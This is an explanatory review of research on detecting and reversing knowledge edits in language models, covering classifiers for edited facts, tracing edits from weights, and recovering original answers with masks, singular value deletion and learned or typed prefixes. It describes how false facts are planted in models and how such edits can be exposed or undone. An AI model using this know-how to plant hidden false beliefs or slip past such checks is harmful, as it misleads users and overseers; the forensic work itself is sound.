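In *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), Youssef, Zhao and colleagues trained classifiers to tell edited facts from unedited ones. They used two older models, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), and facts from two standard datasets, zsRE and CounterFact. For each fact, a classifier received the final layer's hidden state at the end of the question and the model's 1,000 highest probabilities for the next word. It learned from only 126 examples, half of them edited. The table shows its score out of 100 on a measure that balances missed edits against false alarms.

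| Editing method | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98 | 91 | 97 | 93 |
| MEMIT | 89 | 78 | 74 | 75 |
| MALMEN | 76 | 62 | 70 | 68 |
| MEND | 81 | 59 | 73 | 54 |
| None (the same facts in the unedited model) | 48 | 46 | 50 | 50 |

The last row shows that the classifier needed the edit itself and could not succeed by guessing which facts someone would choose to edit. Its main clue seems to have been the edited model's excessive confidence. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) measured this in GPT-2 XL. The model gave the original answers an average probability of 0.045 before editing, and gave the new answers 0.87 after editing with ROME. Unusually high confidence can therefore be a sign of a crude edit, though confidence hardly helps to detect an outdated fact.

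This clue may be weaker in newer models. Holmov and colleagues found that the average probability in Llama 3.2 3B rose about eightfold, but only to 0.0002. An overconfident false answer would also be harder to pick out in a model that is rightly confident about many ordinary facts.

The classifiers worked nearly as well on versions of the same models further trained to follow instructions. On facts edited with ROME in GPT-2 XL, they scored 95 instead of 97. Switching from one set of facts to another lowered the scores only slightly for ROME and MEMIT, but switching in one direction lowered the score for MALMEN to 26 in GPT-J and 7 in GPT-2 XL. Each classifier also had to be trained for a specific editing method, and an investigator might not know which method was used.

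Even the classifier with the best result would raise many false alarms if edits were rare. Tested on ROME edits in GPT-J, it flagged 97.4% of the edited facts, and 98.6% of the facts it flagged had been edited. If the test contained equal numbers of edited and unedited facts, it wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the unedited ones. At that rate, if one fact in every 1,000 had been edited, only about 7% of the facts it flagged would be edited ones.

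Checking facts one at a time also requires a list of facts to check. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, needed no such list because they worked from the edited weights alone. They made 600 edited versions of one weight matrix, each with a single altered fact. They put these into the model in turn and trained one layer of its other weights so that the model would output the new answer, such as "krypton". The prompt was always the same five meaningless tokens, so the model could get the answer only from the edited matrix.

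On new edits made with ROME, accuracy ranged from 91% in Qwen2.5 7B to 99% in GPT-2 XL. It was at least 87% on kinds of relation that were not in the training set. The method resembles the adapters that make a finetuned model describe its own changes, which in this case were false facts. But every matrix contained exactly one edit, so the model was never tested on an unedited one. It also named only the new answer, not the subject or the question. A correct update made with the same method would presumably be just as easy to detect.

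### Recovering the old answer

Three methods recover the answer a model gave before an edit, and they intervene in different places. Holmov and colleagues looked for weights that many edits have in common. They trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the edited matrix, and multiplied the two entry by entry, so that each zero switched off the weight at its position. The same mask had to make the old answer more likely than the new one for thousands of edits, while removing few weights and leaving the model's other behaviour mostly unchanged.

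The mask removed 4.5% to 15.3% of the layer's weights. On edits it had not been trained on, it restored the model's preference for the old answer in 68% to 82% of cases, across ROME and MEMIT and three models of up to 7 billion parameters. Because the mask is the same for every fact, it can't contain the old answers to these unseen questions, so that information must have come from the model.

Holmov and colleagues also traced how the edits worked. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer's contribution to the new answer about 35 times its normal size. Later attention layers then gave this signal too much weight, while later feed-forward layers behaved much as they did for the original fact. The mask removed the excess attention, and when it was applied during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. The researchers conclude that these methods suppress the old fact without erasing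 it. This would explain why such edits often fail to carry over to related facts, since the rest of the model still reflects the old fact.

Youssef and colleagues needed no training and no examples of edits. A mathematical technique called singular value decomposition rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple parts, ordered by size:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …, where σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ ≥ …

A ROME edit adds a single term of this form, usually a large one. The researchers therefore guessed that it would dominate the first few terms, and deleted those. The table shows how often the edited model's next word then matched the original model's.

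| Terms deleted | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 87% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| 15 | 94% | 79% | 80% | 63% |

In GPT-2 XL, the first term is almost identical to the edit, but in Llama 3 the edit is spread over several terms, so deleting one has little effect. Qwen still gave the edited answer a quarter of the time after 15 terms were deleted. The deletions did not harm Llama's results on six standard language tasks.

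Both methods change the weights, so they don't show whether the edited model itself could still produce the old answer. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, showed that it often can. Their method, MEMENTO, puts 16 learned lists of numbers before the question, where the model would normally receive words. They trained this prefix on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others, using GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B and five editing methods. With the prefix, the model's top prediction matched the unedited model's for 80% of the held-out facts. Holmov and colleagues' mask averaged 73% in the same comparison. A prefix of 16 ordinary text tokens, which has to be found by computer search but which anyone could then type, recovered 49%.

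The prefix reduced the measured size of the edit's effect inside the network by 64% to 87%. But the reduction was about the same for the facts it recovered and those it didn't, so it cannot fully explain the recovery. The prefix may also help models recall facts in general, since it raised recall in unedited models from 35.8% to 55.1% on average. Baser and colleagues caution that recovering an answer does not show that the old knowledge remains intact in any particular place in the model.

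These percentages are also not the share of facts recovered, because the researchers often compared only the next word or part of a word, and the original model's next word was not always an answer. For the prompt "Malha, in", GPT-J originally continued with a phrase beginning "the state of". After Youssef and colleagues reversed an edit to that fact, it continued with "the north of the country". The first word matches, but the model has not recovered a fact. Some of Baser and colleagues' matches may be of this kind too, since by a strict count the unedited models they tested began with the expected answer only 21% of the time.

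The old answer may also be wrong. Developers can use edits to correct outdated facts, for example by changing the governor of Pennsylvania from Wolf to Shapiro. Reversing every edit would then bring Wolf back. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead weaken only selected entries within the largest terms of the decomposition. They report that this can reverse chosen edits while preserving others, as long as the model does not contain too many edits. However, someone must first specify which facts to reverse.

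### What the edited model gives without help

Before Holmov and colleagues applied their mask, the edited models ranked the old answer above the new one in at most 7% of cases, and in fewer than 2% in most settings. The old fact often remains in the model after an edit, but ordinary questions rarely elicit it.

Pressing a model sometimes brings back the old answer. For example, a warning about false training led the model edited with AlphaEdit to give the true result of the Kansas vote. But the question already pointed to the claim in doubt, and returning to the old answer is different from reporting that someone had changed it.

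The recovery methods don't produce such a report either. The text version of MEMENTO, which requires no access to the weights once someone has found the prompt, leads the model to write "radium" instead of "krypton", but the model doesn't add that it had two answers or that one of them came from an edit. The researcher, who knows both answers, draws that conclusion by comparing them. A user who asks what Marie Curie discovered without that prompt would most likely read "krypton" and see no sign that the model could still produce the right answer.
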